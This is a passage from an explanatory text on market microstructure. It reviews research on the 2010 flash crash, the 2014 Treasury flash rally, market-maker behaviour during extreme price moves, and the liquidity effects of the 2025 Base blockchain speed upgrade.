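The regulators relied partly on early work by four economists with access to confidential exchange records, which identify the buyer and seller in every trade. In the version published in 2017, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they had traded from 3 to 6 May. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little as intermediaries, and called the 16 most active of these high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Fundamental buyers and sellers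 were accounts whose positions had changed substantially by the end of the day. Most of the remaining volume came from opportunistic traders, a mixed group that probably included the arbitrageurs.

| Group | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 12.1% | 10.0% |
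| Opportunistic traders | 30.8% | 40.1% |

Total volume more than doubled on 6 May, to 5.1 million contracts, so high-frequency traders traded about three quarters more than usual even though their share fell. But their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The remaining 30,000 or so were several times what all the intermediaries together were willing to hold. Opportunistic traders bought most of them, probably while selling shares as a hedge.

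Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang to explain why the intermediaries had so little capacity. In the model, being constantly present in a market is costly, so firms prepare for ordinary imbalances. A rare, very large sale then finds buyers only after the price has dropped far enough to attract them. On this view, a crash can happen without anyone panicking or changing strategy.

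The records partly support this. On the three earlier days, when the price rose by one step (0.25 index points) within a second, high-frequency traders bought about 32 contracts on balance and market makers sold about 14. When it fell, high-frequency traders sold and market makers bought. During the crash, the high-frequency traders' response stayed about the same, but the market makers almost stopped buying as the price fell and tended to sell a second later. However, the changes in the market makers' behaviour roughly cancelled out over several seconds, and until after the pause they held on to the contracts they had accumulated. The regressions behind these figures explain only 2–4% of the second-to-second changes in either group's position.

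The unchanged response of high-frequency traders offers limited reassurance, because they normally sold into falling prices. Even on quiet days, about half of their volume came from taking other people's waiting orders. They made about 34% of such purchases at the lowest ask, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought just before the ask rose and 15% of the first 100 just afterwards. Firms racing to trade at outdated prices would produce this pattern. Counting them simply as liquidity providers because they trade constantly would confuse volume with liquidity, as the selling program's design did.

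It is harder to tell whether high-frequency traders withdrew, because the data contain only completed trades. A high-frequency trader that cancelled most of its waiting orders and kept trading with the rest could look normal in these records. Waiting buy orders almost vanished, so many providers must have cancelled them or stopped replacing those that traded. The findings therefore don't show that high-frequency traders kept supplying liquidity as usual, although people sometimes cite them that way.

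*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling pressure. The 2017 version stresses instead that their trading pattern did not change. Both can be true, because a trading pattern that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage when buyers must be found for 30,000 contracts.

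### Competing explanations

The regulators' account starts from the fund's order, but critics have questioned whether one order can explain so much of the crash. The program accounted for at most 35,000 of the net 80,000 contracts that fundamental sellers sold before the pause. The data company Nanex argued that the program submitted only limit orders that waited for buyers. But an analysis by Menkveld and Yueshen, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote in reply, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

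The program's behaviour after the pause is a stronger reason for doubt. It sold the remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, roughly 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising quickly. If the amount of selling alone determined the price, the price should have fallen fastest then. The order probably mattered because it arrived in an already thin market and used up the intermediaries' limited capacity. By 2:46, prices were low enough to attract other buyers, who had had a moment to notice them.

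US authorities identified another possible contributor in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with posting, on 6 May and other days, large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Such orders make selling pressure look heavier than it is, which would have given buyers another reason to hold back.

#### Was the order flow toxic?

In a different account published in 2011, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued that order flow had been abnormally toxic for hours before the crash, which eventually led liquidity providers to leave the market. They call order flow toxic when it causes providers losses from adverse selection. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume, calculates the gap between purchases and sales as a share of each block, and averages these shares. A block of 1,000 contracts with 700 purchases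 and 300 sales would score 0.4.

In the Glosten–Milgrom example, the expected gap equals *m*, the share of informed traders, which sets the spread, because informed traders all trade in the same direction and the other traders' trades balance out. A reliable measure of this kind would give an exchange or a trader warning that providers were about to leave.

Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), disputed that the VPIN measure works. They found that it peaked after the crash, not before, and that it predicted volatility poorly once they allowed for volume and past volatility. Much of its apparent success came from a mechanical link to how busy the market was. In its original form, the measure counts a whole minute of trading as purchases or as sales, depending on whether the price rose or fell, and then compares the two within blocks of fixed trading volume. When trading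 is slow, a block spans several minutes, and their purchases and sales partly cancel out. When trading is frantic, a whole block can fit inside a single minute, so it scores the maximum of 1 whatever the actual mix of purchases and sales. Easley and colleagues defended the measure in a published rejoinder, and the dispute is largely about how to classify trades.

Even with perfect data on purchases and sales, VPIN would have counted the mutual fund's one-sided selling as toxic. Yet the fund was selling to hedge and, as far as anyone has shown, had no special information about where the index was going. The quick recovery suggests that much of the selling was not based on lasting news. Providers could not know this at 2:44, so some may have withdrawn because they wrongly suspected informed trading. This version of the toxicity explanation is plausible, and it doesn't depend on whether VPIN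 gave a warning.

#### Did the splitting of trade among venues matter?

The E-mini trades on only one exchange, but investors can also trade the same index through SPY or the underlying shares on many competing venues. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Arbitrageurs normally let a seller in one market reach buyers in the other, so without them each market has to absorb its own selling.

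The depth figures partly support this. At the low point, SPY still had about a quarter of its morning buy orders, while the E-mini had less than 1%. But SPY's remaining orders were equivalent to only about 1,200 E-mini contracts, compared with 1,050 in the E-mini itself. A perfect link between the two would have roughly doubled the visible depth, which would still have been tiny compared with the selling. Arbitrageurs also told the regulators that they were buying futures and selling shares throughout the fall, so the link cannot have failed completely. Fragmentation seems more important in the second collapse. Madhavan found that trading was relatively fragmented in the exchange-traded funds that traded at stub-quote prices.

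### A failure of liquidity

Most accounts class the crash as a failure mainly because prices recovered. US share indices were already down more than 4% before the sudden drop, then fell another 5–6% and regained that within half an hour. They ended the day about 3% down, so the day's bad news had a lasting effect. Liquidity providers need some reversal as payment for carrying inventory, but in the examples from New York specialists the reversals were fractions of a percent over days, and the same reasoning cannot justify selling a share for one cent.

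There is also direct evidence of a feedback loop. Falling prices triggered stop orders, which added sales, and automatic pauses in providers' systems, which removed buyers. High-frequency traders reached their position limits and began to resell what they had bought, raising the volume that the fund's program was following. The earlier loss of depth, between the morning and 2:30, belongs in a different category because providers had good reason to be careful and the market was still working.

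Liquidity returned to the futures market right after a forced five-second pause in trading. The regulators credit the pause with giving buyers time to return, which is plausible because no one could trade against an outdated quote during it. But a single case can't show what would have happened without the pause, and the price had by then fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. The stock market also had market-wide trading halts, but the fall was not large enough to trigger them, and liquidity providers returned on their own in about 15 minutes. Regulators afterwards added limits on how far a single share's price can move.

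Each provider's decision to stop was also defensible on its own. A firm that can't tell whether its data are wrong should not be trading, and one firm's absence would hardly have mattered. But many firms had set similar limits, so one price move stopped them at the same time.

The cost fell heavily on people who had sold at the market price or relied on stop orders, many of them small investors. The 60% rule determined whether they got their money back. If a $40 share had sold for $15, the trade was cancelled, but if it had sold for $17, the trade stood and the seller lost $23 a share to the buyer.

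## Which market makers stay during sudden price moves

The trade records from 6 May 2010 can't show which firms cancelled their waiting orders, but in the US Treasury market in 2014, investigators could match waiting orders to the firms that had posted them. On the Nasdaq, Toronto and Paris exchanges, researchers could at least see what kind of trader had supplied the liquidity in each trade.

### Twelve minutes in US government bonds

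At 8:30 a.m. on 15 October 2014, US retail sales figures came out slightly worse than expected. Such news would normally have lowered the yield on the 10-year Treasury note, which falls when the note's price rises, by about 2 basis points. Instead, the yield fell by 11 basis points in 25 minutes. An hour later, with no further news, it fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes, then rose back to 1.99% over the next five. The note's price had risen by roughly 1.4% and then fallen by slightly less, which would be unremarkable for a single share but was extraordinary for the world's most liquid government bond market.

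The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), written by staff of five US agencies, reconstructs the events of that morning. It distinguishes bank dealers, which also serve clients, from principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely through programs. Many principal trading firms are high-frequency traders, but the agencies avoided that term because they found it hard to define.

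Depth fell just before 8:30, as it usually does before scheduled news, and recovered straight afterwards. It then shrank over the next hour, mainly because principal trading firms left fewer orders waiting. At 9:33:45 somebody bought 3,000 futures contracts on the 10-year note with one market order, and at 9:34:07 somebody bought another 2,100. Orders of this size are common, but this time providers did not fully replace the sell orders the purchases used up. Between 9:30 and 9:45, depth in the 10-year note was about a fifth of its average for that time of day, while trading volume reached six to ten times its usual level.

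The two groups of providers reacted differently. These are their shares of the market for the notes themselves, excluding futures:

| | 9:33–9:39, price rising | 9:39–9:45, price falling |
|---|---|---|
| Principal trading firms, share of trading | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Bank dealers, share of trading | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Principal trading firms, share of depth at the three best prices | 80% | about 65% |
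| Bank dealers, share of depth at the three best prices | under 15% | about 30% |

Bank dealers moved their quotes far from the current price, and at times as the price rose they had few or no sell orders in the book. By the definition used here, they briefly withdrew from one side of the market, although they kept trading and their total volume rose. Principal trading firms posted much smaller orders but kept them close to the current price. These firms therefore accounted for most of the fall in depth but still supplied most of the depth that remained.

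Their small quotes probably explain why the market kept working as it thinned. The average futures spread that day was 1.2 price steps, compared with about 1.05 on calm days. Trading never stopped, the price did not skip levels, and the trading platforms cancelled no trades. A buyer of a few notes would have noticed little except the moving price, but anyone buying $100 million worth would have had to accept prices far from the best one.

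Principal trading firms also helped push the price up. Some of their programs sold through waiting orders as the price rose, but others bought with market orders. Order records show that most of these purchases enlarged positions that the buying programs already held. This contradicts an explanation the agencies first considered, that the firms were buying to offset what their market-making programs had just sold. The firms' combined position ended up almost where it started, so a study that looked only at that total would have found nothing unusual.

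Nobody has identified what started the rise. The reversal began when several large sell orders became visible in the futures market, where traders see only the ten best prices on each side. Most of these orders never traded, because the price turned before reaching them. The timing could be a coincidence, but a model by Cespa and Vives, summarized by IESE, suggests why visibility might matter. In the model, illiquidity can cause more illiquidity when traders can't see the overall flow of orders.

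### One share or many

We can't tell from a single morning whether fast traders usually stay. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) examined thousands of smaller episodes in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*. They found that high-frequency traders supplied liquidity when one share moved sharply but took it when several moved together. Sokolov, a co-author, gives the detailed results in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

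The data cover trading in 40 large US companies on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009, including trades by 26 firms that the exchange had identified as high-frequency traders. The researchers divided trading into ten-second intervals and removed the part of each price change that recent returns could predict. They defined extreme price movements as the 0.1% of intervals with the largest remaining changes. The price changed by an average of 0.48% in these 45,200 intervals, about 17 times the usual change.

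For each movement, the study measured how many shares high-frequency traders took, by trading in the direction of the move with market orders, and how many they supplied, by trading against it through waiting orders. On average, they took 2,296 shares and supplied 2,539, a net supply of 243. But they supplied a net 1,296 shares when one stock moved alone, and took a net 549 shares per stock when two or more moved in the same ten seconds, as happened in 57% of the movements. Net supply was about zero when two stocks moved together and negative when three or more did.

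High-frequency traders supplied more liquidity in larger price moves, from a net 116 shares in the smallest quarter of moves to 546 in the largest. They supplied liquidity whether or not the price later reversed, so they were not just choosing the moves that would make them money.

Brogaard and colleagues attribute the switch to risk limits. A firm that buys ten falling stocks at once may hold a larger and riskier position than one that buys a single stock, even if it buys less of each. The researchers estimated how much high-frequency traders could lose in the next ten seconds on what they had just acquired. The estimate rose from $936 when one stock moved to over $5,000 when more than ten did. These sums are tiny for 26 firms because they cover only ten seconds of trading on one exchange, so they show at most that the risk grows. The data also fit another explanation. Several stocks falling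 together suggest news about the whole economy, which gives a provider more reason to fear that sellers know something it doesn't.

Nasdaq handled only 30–40% of the trading in these shares, so the traders may have behaved differently elsewhere. Two thirds of the movements also occurred between September and November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. The results also seem to depend on the length of the interval. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds, while slower traders helped prices recover. A firm that takes liquidity in the first second and supplies more over the next nine would count as a supplier over the full ten seconds.

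### Why market makers scale back together

The liquidity of different shares tends to rise and fall together, partly because liquidity providers respond to the same conditions. Anand and Venkataraman (2016), in *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making*, used Toronto Stock Exchange records that identify individual trading accounts, and found that market makers scale back together when conditions are unfavourable. This happens among market makers in the same share and across different shares, for large companies as well as small ones.

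High volatility went with more market making and higher profits, even after allowing for volume, so it was not among the unfavourable conditions. The draft *Should Exchanges impose Market Maker obligations?* (Anand and Venkataraman, 2013) compares designated market makers, which have a duty to the exchange to keep quoting, with voluntary ones, across 1,286 shares over 245 days in 2006. The records don't label the voluntary market makers, so the researchers looked for accounts that traded like designated ones, mostly through waiting orders and with small positions at the end of the day.

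Voluntary market makers took part on 31% of a share's calm days and 42% of its volatile days. Trading volume made a larger difference. Market makers took part on 44% of a share's busiest days and 28% of its quietest. For the smallest companies, those figures were 22% and 4%. When trading volume is low, a market maker who has just bought may have to wait hours for a buyer, and earns few spreads in the meantime.

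On this evidence, more activity attracts market makers, though the link may partly reflect the volume that their own trades add. But their participation also rose slightly, from 48.7% to 51% of days, on the day before companies announced earnings, when they should have been most afraid of informed traders. These figures are daily, so a firm that traded all morning and left during a ten-minute fall would still count as present. There was also no event like the flash crash in 2006.

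### Designated market makers in Paris

Exchanges often reward some firms, called designated market makers, for promising to supply liquidity. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, tested whether these firms keep buying when prices drop suddenly. They used every order in 37 large French shares on the Paris exchange in 2013. Each order's label shows whether the firm submitted it as a designated market maker, for itself, or for a client, and the French regulator had classified the firms by speed.

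Their definition of a sudden fall differs from the ten-second one. Every second, they calculated

*T* = *c* × (recent price trend ÷ recent volatility),

where *c* is a scaling factor that makes *T* follow a standard normal distribution in ordinary conditions. The trend covers roughly the last 5 minutes and the volatility roughly the last 25. A fall counted when *T* dropped below about −4.9. This finds steady one-way slides that may contain no dramatic moment. In one of them, shares in the engineering company Technip lost 2.35% in 15 minutes through steps of ordinary size. Only about a quarter of the falls would have qualified under a simple ten-second rule.

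The researchers found 148 falls, with an average loss of 1.35% over nine and a half minutes. They called 121 of them isolated, because they affected at most four shares at once. The other 27 were shared falls, which hit 14 shares on 17 April and 13 on 3 September. The researchers divided each fall, from its start to the lowest price, into three equal phases, and estimated which groups bought and sold on balance:

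| Group | Isolated: early | Middle | Late | Shared: early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banks' designated market makers | +0.29* | +0.18* | +0.23* | +0.01 | −0.16 | −0.37* |
| High-frequency firms' designated market makers | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.13* | −0.09 |
| Investment banks' fast trading for themselves | −0.15* | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.16* | −0.35* | −0.09 |
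| Investment banks' clients | −0.02 | −0.08* | −0.27* | +0.05 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Slower traders | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.18* | +0.47* | +0.54* |

Estimates are in standard deviations of a group's net purchases over ten seconds, and an asterisk marks those unlikely to be due to chance. Investment banks trading for themselves sold first in both isolated and shared falls. In isolated falls, the banks' designated market makers bought throughout, almost entirely through waiting buy orders. In shared falls, these market makers ended up selling, and slower traders did the buying.

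The market makers stayed in the market during the shared falls. Late in these falls, the banks' market makers sold through both market orders and waiting sell orders. High-frequency firms also sold through waiting orders, but bought some of the shares back with market orders. Both groups were therefore supplying liquidity to buyers when sellers needed it. A count of how often they had orders in the book would not show this mismatch.

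The banks' market makers lost about €2,800 on average by staying in the market during each isolated fall. The banks' own trading gained about €2,200, though that estimate is less certain. In shared falls, the market makers' average loss was only €76, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A regression in the same study indicates that they gained in shared falls, mainly at the expense of slower traders. The two calculations differ on whether market makers made money in shared falls, but both show that they avoided the losses they suffered in isolated falls.

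Prices recovered only about a quarter of the drop after isolated falls and a third after shared ones, so the first sellers were probably well informed on average, and market makers who sold alongside them were protecting themselves sensibly. The larger recovery after shared falls suggests that the market makers' selling also helped push prices too low.

The comparison between isolated and shared falls is weaker than it looks, because all 27 shared falls happened on two days. The French government announced austerity measures on the first day, and the researchers know of no important news on the second. The result is still worth taking seriously, mainly because Brogaard and colleagues found the same switch in another country, using a different definition and many more events.

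### What the contracts require

In 2013 a designated market maker in Paris had to quote both a buying and a selling price at least 95% of the time. It had to be at the best price only 10% of the time in each share, showing at least €5,000 there. From June the exchange also required minimum monthly amounts of trading through resting orders.

These terms allow a firm to withdraw during a sudden fall. The Paris trading day lasts eight and a half hours, so 5% of it is about 25 minutes, and nine out of ten of the falls lasted less than 20. A firm could have cancelled every order for an entire fall and still met the 95% rule. It could also have moved its quotes far below the market, since quotes at any price count. Even without an exception for extreme conditions, the contract's use of averages allows a firm to be absent for the worst ten minutes of the day.

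In exchange, the firm received a rebate of up to 0.22 basis points when others traded against its waiting orders and paid as little as 0.30 basis points when it used market orders, instead of the standard fee of 0.55 for both. The contract also exempted it from a French tax on high-frequency trading. Bellia and colleagues estimate that the rebate earned the banks' market makers about €25 per fall. Even if they had bought everything that anyone sold during a fall, the rebate would have averaged only €160, compared with the €2,800 they lost.

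Since 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules have required firms that make markets with algorithms to sign binding agreements with the exchange. Bellia and colleagues argue that Paris already had such agreements in 2013 and that they did not prevent sudden falls. This casts doubt on the approach but does not test MiFID II itself, because the data are five years older than the rules and agreements differ in their terms.

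The Toronto Stock Exchange (TSX) was stricter in 2006, requiring its designated market makers to keep each share's spread below a set maximum and guarantee to fill orders up to a certain size. TSX's *Market Maker Program* still includes a spread goal for each security. A limit on the spread rules out the one-cent bids that market makers in US shares used to meet their duty in 2010.

Some evidence suggests that the Toronto duties kept firms trading in quiet markets. In the smallest companies, designated market makers were active on over 70% of the quietest days, when voluntary ones were almost absent, and took part in about one trade in four. On days without voluntary market makers, the designated ones held positions five to ten times as large during the day and earned less. An earlier version of the study, *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making* (2012), also reports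 that designated market makers reduced the illiquidity caused by other market makers withdrawing together.

But a duty that works in calm markets may fail in a crash. Anand and Venkataraman point out that most exchanges rely on trading halts in extreme conditions, because no market maker could afford to support prices in a collapsing market. Halts don't cover every sudden fall, however. None of the 148 falls in Paris was large or fast enough to trigger the exchange's price limits.

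### Losses, pay and slower buyers

The New York specialists described earlier supplied less liquidity after they had lost money, and there are hints that faster firms do the same. On days with several extreme price movements, high-frequency traders in the Nasdaq data supplied liquidity on balance in the first four, but not in later ones. In Paris, the more the banks' market makers had bought in the first two phases of a shared fall, the more they sold in the third. They may have reached their position limits, as high-frequency traders did in 2010. Bellia and colleagues think it more likely that the market makers recognized informed selling and copied it. The market makers' late sales did tend to follow earlier sales by the banks and their clients. Two days of shared falls are too few to show which explanation matters more, and neither study measured the firms' losses before they stopped buying.

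The firms could have afforded to stay in the market during more falls. The banks' market makers lost about €340,000 across all 121 isolated falls, roughly 6% of the €5.5 million that Bellia and colleagues estimate they earned from market making that year. But firms that left during falls could still keep nearly all of those earnings, so the profits they made in calm periods gave them no incentive to stay. Paying more for liquidity supplied during a fall would change this, as would judging firms by their worst ten minutes instead of a monthly average, but nobody in these studies tried either.

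In 2006 the Toronto Stock Exchange rewarded its designated market makers by letting them automatically take 40% of incoming orders, up to the guaranteed size, ahead of traders who had waited longer. The exchange later bundled assignments, so that a firm that wanted to make markets in large companies also had to serve small ones. *Cross-subsidizing liquidity* (Foley, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that bundling significantly reduced trading costs in small companies' shares without harming trading in large companies' shares. This shows that profits in one market can pay for duties in another, but not that those profits would keep a firm buying when all its assigned shares fall at once.

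Even a well-paid market maker holds little inventory, so someone else must eventually buy. Bellia and colleagues looked for periods when selling was at least as heavy as in the sudden falls but no such fall occurred. Designated market makers often sold in those periods too, but slower traders bought much more than they had during the sudden falls. These results partly support a 2026 article from City St George's, a London university, which argues that compulsory market making treats the symptoms of a fragile market and not its cause. The results suggest that a duty to quote helps mainly by giving slower buyers time to notice the lower price, which took them minutes in the Paris falls.

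## A tenfold faster blockchain: the Base upgrade of July 2025

In every case so far, the pace of trading changed alongside something else, such as news, the sale of a very large position, or a financial crisis. The July 2025 upgrade of Base, a blockchain run by the US crypto company Coinbase, came closer to changing speed alone. It cut the time between batches of trades from two seconds to 200 milliseconds. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (Jia and Yu, 2026) compared one market on Base with its counterpart on Arbitrum, a similar blockchain that kept its timing. After the upgrade the market on Base followed outside prices more closely, but it became less liquid.

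### Pools instead of order books

A blockchain is a shared ledger to which computers add transactions in batches called blocks. An order on an exchange can trade the moment it arrives, but a blockchain transaction waits for the next block. Whoever assembles the block decides the order of its transactions. On Base, Coinbase does this by running a system called the sequencer, which puts the transactions with the highest fees first.

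Much blockchain trading takes place in liquidity pools, which are programs that hold reserves of two assets and price each trade by a formula. The simplest formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 units of the cryptocurrency ether and $250,000, which implies a price of $2,500. A buyer who takes out 1 ether must raise the dollar reserve to 25,000,000/99, or $252,525, and so pays $2,525. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase costs $2,502.50. More capital in a pool therefore means that a trade moves the price less, as more depth does in an order book. The providers of that capital share a fee on every trade, which is 0.05% in the pools that Jia and Yu studied.

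The formula does not respond to news. If ether rises to $2,550 elsewhere, the pool keeps offering it from $2,500 upwards until somebody trades. Ignoring fees, an arbitrageur can buy 0.985 ether, worth $2,512, for $2,488. This trade raises the pool's price to $2,550 and costs the providers about $25, a loss from adverse selection.

A market maker on an exchange would try to cancel its outdated quote. The equivalent here is to take capital out of the pool, but a withdrawal is a transaction that also has to wait for a block. If it waits for the same block as the arbitrage trade, the one with the higher fee goes first. The providers together lose $25, but one who owns 10% of the pool saves only $2.50 by leaving in time, so that provider can't profitably outbid an arbitrageur who stands to gain the full $25.

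### From an auction to a race

In Jia and Yu's model, two arbitrageurs send messages that each take a random time to reach the sequencer. When the pool's price becomes outdated, both send a trade and offer the sequencer a share of the profit. Neither knows whether the other's message has arrived.

Once the first message is in, one of two things happens. If the second arrives before the next block, the two compete in an auction and the higher offer wins. If the block comes first, the first arbitrageur trades alone and the second is too late, whatever it offered. With messages arriving at rate *λ* and blocks at rate *B*, the chance of an auction is

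*λ*/(*B* + *λ*),

which is also the share of the profit that the sequencer collects on average. Faster blocks make auctions rarer. A high offer then seldom changes who wins, but the winner still has to pay it, so arbitrageurs offer less.

The data allow a rough test. Before the upgrade, blockchain fees took 56% of arbitrageurs' profits in the Base pool. The formula gives 56% for two-second blocks if messages take 1.6 seconds on average. Keeping that delay fixed gives predictions for other speeds:

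| Time between blocks | Share of arbitrage profit paid in fees | Formula with a 1.6-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds (Ethereum) | about 96% | 88% |
| 2 seconds (Base before) | 56% | 56%, by construction |
| 0.2 seconds (Base after) | 12% | 11% |

The model's prediction for the faster Base is very close, but it relies on a delay of 1.6 seconds. That seems too long, since Jia and Yu note that a message between distant regions can take around a tenth of a second. With a delay that short, the formula predicts a smaller fall, from 95% to 67%. The model seems right about the direction, but its accuracy may be partly luck.

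### Why one provider can leave in time

The model also has an active provider, which watches outside prices and can withdraw its capital, and many passive ones, which leave theirs in the pool. The active provider's messages are no faster than the arbitrageurs', and it always loses if its withdrawal and an arbitrage trade land in the same block. To escape a loss, it has to reach the sequencer before both arbitrageurs, which happens a third of the time, and a block then has to come before either of them arrives. The chance of both is

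⅓ × *B*/(*B* + 2*λ*).

With the 1.6-second delay, this is about 9% for two-second blocks and 27% for 200-millisecond blocks. The provider gives up fees while it is out of the pool, so on a slow chain it does better to stay in. Above a certain block speed, withdrawing is more profitable. The provider then shares the fees from ordinary customers but only some of the losses to arbitrageurs, while passive providers share in every loss. Jia and Yu call this cream-skimming.

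Depth starts to fall even before this happens. Faster blocks bring in fees, because fewer customers give up while waiting, but they also let arbitrageurs trade more often. New capital enters the pool until the fees per dollar deposited just cover the cost of tying up that dollar plus its arbitrage losses. Leaving the active provider aside, depth is therefore proportional to

fee income ÷ (holding cost + arbitrage losses per unit of capital).

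The next table applies this to a hypothetical pool. Customers wait 250 seconds on average before giving up, and each arbitrage trade costs providers the same as keeping their capital in the pool for ten seconds. With instant blocks, an arbitrage trade would occur every 4.5 seconds.

| Time between blocks | Customers served | Arbitrage trades per minute | Depth (50-second blocks = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
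| 100 seconds | 71% | 0.6 | 93 |
| 50 seconds | 83% | 1.1 | 100 |
| 10 seconds | 96% | 4.1 | 81 |
| 1 second | nearly 100% | 10.9 | 50 |
| 0.1 seconds | nearly 100% | 13.0 | 45 |

Once nearly every customer gets served, faster blocks add only arbitrage. The best speed depends heavily on how patient customers are, and Jia and Yu's proof assumes that they are fairly patient. If customers gave up after a few seconds, the best speed would be much faster. Jia and Yu do not claim to know the best speed for any real blockchain.

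### What happened on Base

The study follows pools on Base and Arbitrum in which people trade ether for a dollar-backed token. It compares 16 May to 6 July 2025 with 17 July to 15 September, omitting the ten days in between, when Coinbase was introducing the new system. For each measure, Jia and Yu subtract the change on Arbitrum from the change on Base. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both chains equally, such as the 66% rise in ether's average price.

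Depth fell by about 19% relative to Arbitrum. These are some of the other results, with spreads, fees and profits in basis points of the amount traded:

| | Base before | Base after | Change relative to Arbitrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective spread on trades of about 1 ether | 0.17 | 0.25 | +0.07 |
| Blockchain fees paid by arbitrageurs | 3.92 | 0.66 | −3.26 |
| Arbitrageurs' profit after fees | 2.31 | 4.52 | +2.73 |
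| Active provider's profit | 0.26 | 1.28 | +0.73 |
| Daily volume, in ether | 27,200 | 20,800 | −18% |

The effective spread is the gap between the price a trader got and the pool's price just before the trade, excluding the pool's fee. Jia and Yu found that it rose by 47%, or 0.07 basis points, which is about three cents on a trade of 1 ether. The pool's fee on that trade was about two dollars, so the total cost rose by less than 2%. The upgrade may not have caused all of the increase, because spreads on Arbitrum also rose, by about 10% from a lower starting level. The study found no significant widening for trades above roughly 3 ether.

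Price impact in a pool is inversely proportional to depth, so a 19% loss of depth should widen the spread by about 23%. The spread widened by more than that, even allowing for Arbitrum's increase. The pool may have been shallower when people traded than it was on average, as one would expect if a large provider withdraws whenever the price moves.

After the upgrade, the active provider left about 66% less time between depositing and withdrawing, without paying more for priority. Trades that cost providers more than they earned in fees fell from 63% to 47% of its exposure, but only from 83% to 77% for the whole pool. The active provider's average daily profit rose from $9 to $652.

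Volume fell as speed rose, so a surge in the amount traded can't explain the thinner pool. However, the number of trades tripled, from about 31,000 to 92,000 a day, and so did the number of addresses trading, so activity rose by the definition used here. The average trade shrank from 0.89 ether to 0.23. Because the mix of traders changed along with the speed, the study can't fully separate their effects.

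### Weak points in the evidence

The findings about active provision on Base come from a single wallet, the only one that met the study's criteria. When Jia and Yu looked only at the four weeks on either side of the launch period, depth fell by about 10% instead of 19%, and the wallet's faster withdrawals and higher profit were no longer statistically significant. When they tested a fake launch date in June, most effects disappeared, as they should, but the wallet's avoidance of costly trades partly remained, so the wallet may have started changing its behaviour before the upgrade.

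Providers' losses are a bigger problem for the model. In the model, every arbitrage trade costs each unit of capital the same amount, so more frequent arbitrage must hurt passive providers more. On Base, the daily number of arbitrage trades rose from 683 to 1,728, yet the pool's total loss to them fell from $10,200 to $7,200 a day. On Arbitrum, the daily loss rose from $8,800 to $10,500. Faster blocks apparently let arbitrageurs correct the price while the gap was still small. These figures leave out trades at gaps below 10 basis points, some of which were surely arbitrage, but the share of costly trades in the whole pool also fell, which suggests smaller losses as well.

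The drop in depth is much better established than the reason for it. Passive providers may have withdrawn capital because they were earning less, as the active provider took more of the fees and fewer of the losses, but the study doesn't report their profits separately. Some may have moved to other pools on Base.

Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, studied the same upgrade but a different kind of arbitrage, in which bots exploit price differences among pools on Base. Bots that search for opportunities on the blockchain itself fell from 50–60% of this arbitrage by value to around 30%. They also describe a boom in tokens linked to AI agents, which was fading on Base at about that time. They doubt that it explains their result, but a comparison with Arbitrum can't remove the effect of a boom specific to Base.

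### Does speed hurt liquidity on exchanges?

Traders also race to trade at outdated prices in stock markets. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied price gaps between E-mini futures and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Traders spent heavily on speed, and the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per opportunity hardly changed.

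The remedy they proposed was to collect orders over a short interval and fill them all together at one price. Base with two-second blocks was a little like this. However, fast traders in the proposed auction compete by offering better prices, which protects the provider with the outdated quote, whereas on Base they competed by paying the sequencer, and the providers got nothing. The upgrade therefore provides little evidence about whether such auctions would work on a stock exchange.

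*Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2017) models the race between market makers updating their quotes and fast traders trying to trade on outdated ones. In the model, a faster exchange can improve or worsen liquidity, and it does more harm when there is a lot of news relative to the number of ordinary customers. The Base pool looks like such a market, since over three quarters of its flow cost providers more than the fee.

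The evidence from exchanges is just as mixed. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) found that adverse selection and trading costs fell when rain or snow interrupted the microwave links that the fastest US traders use to send data between Chicago and New York. By contrast, *Latency, Liquidity and Price Discovery* (Riordan and Storkenmaier, 2012) found narrower spreads after the German exchange Xetra cut its response time from about 50 milliseconds to 10 in 2007. *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) found wider spreads but more accurate prices, the same combination as on Base, after the New York Stock Exchange cut the time it took to fill market orders from ten seconds to under one.

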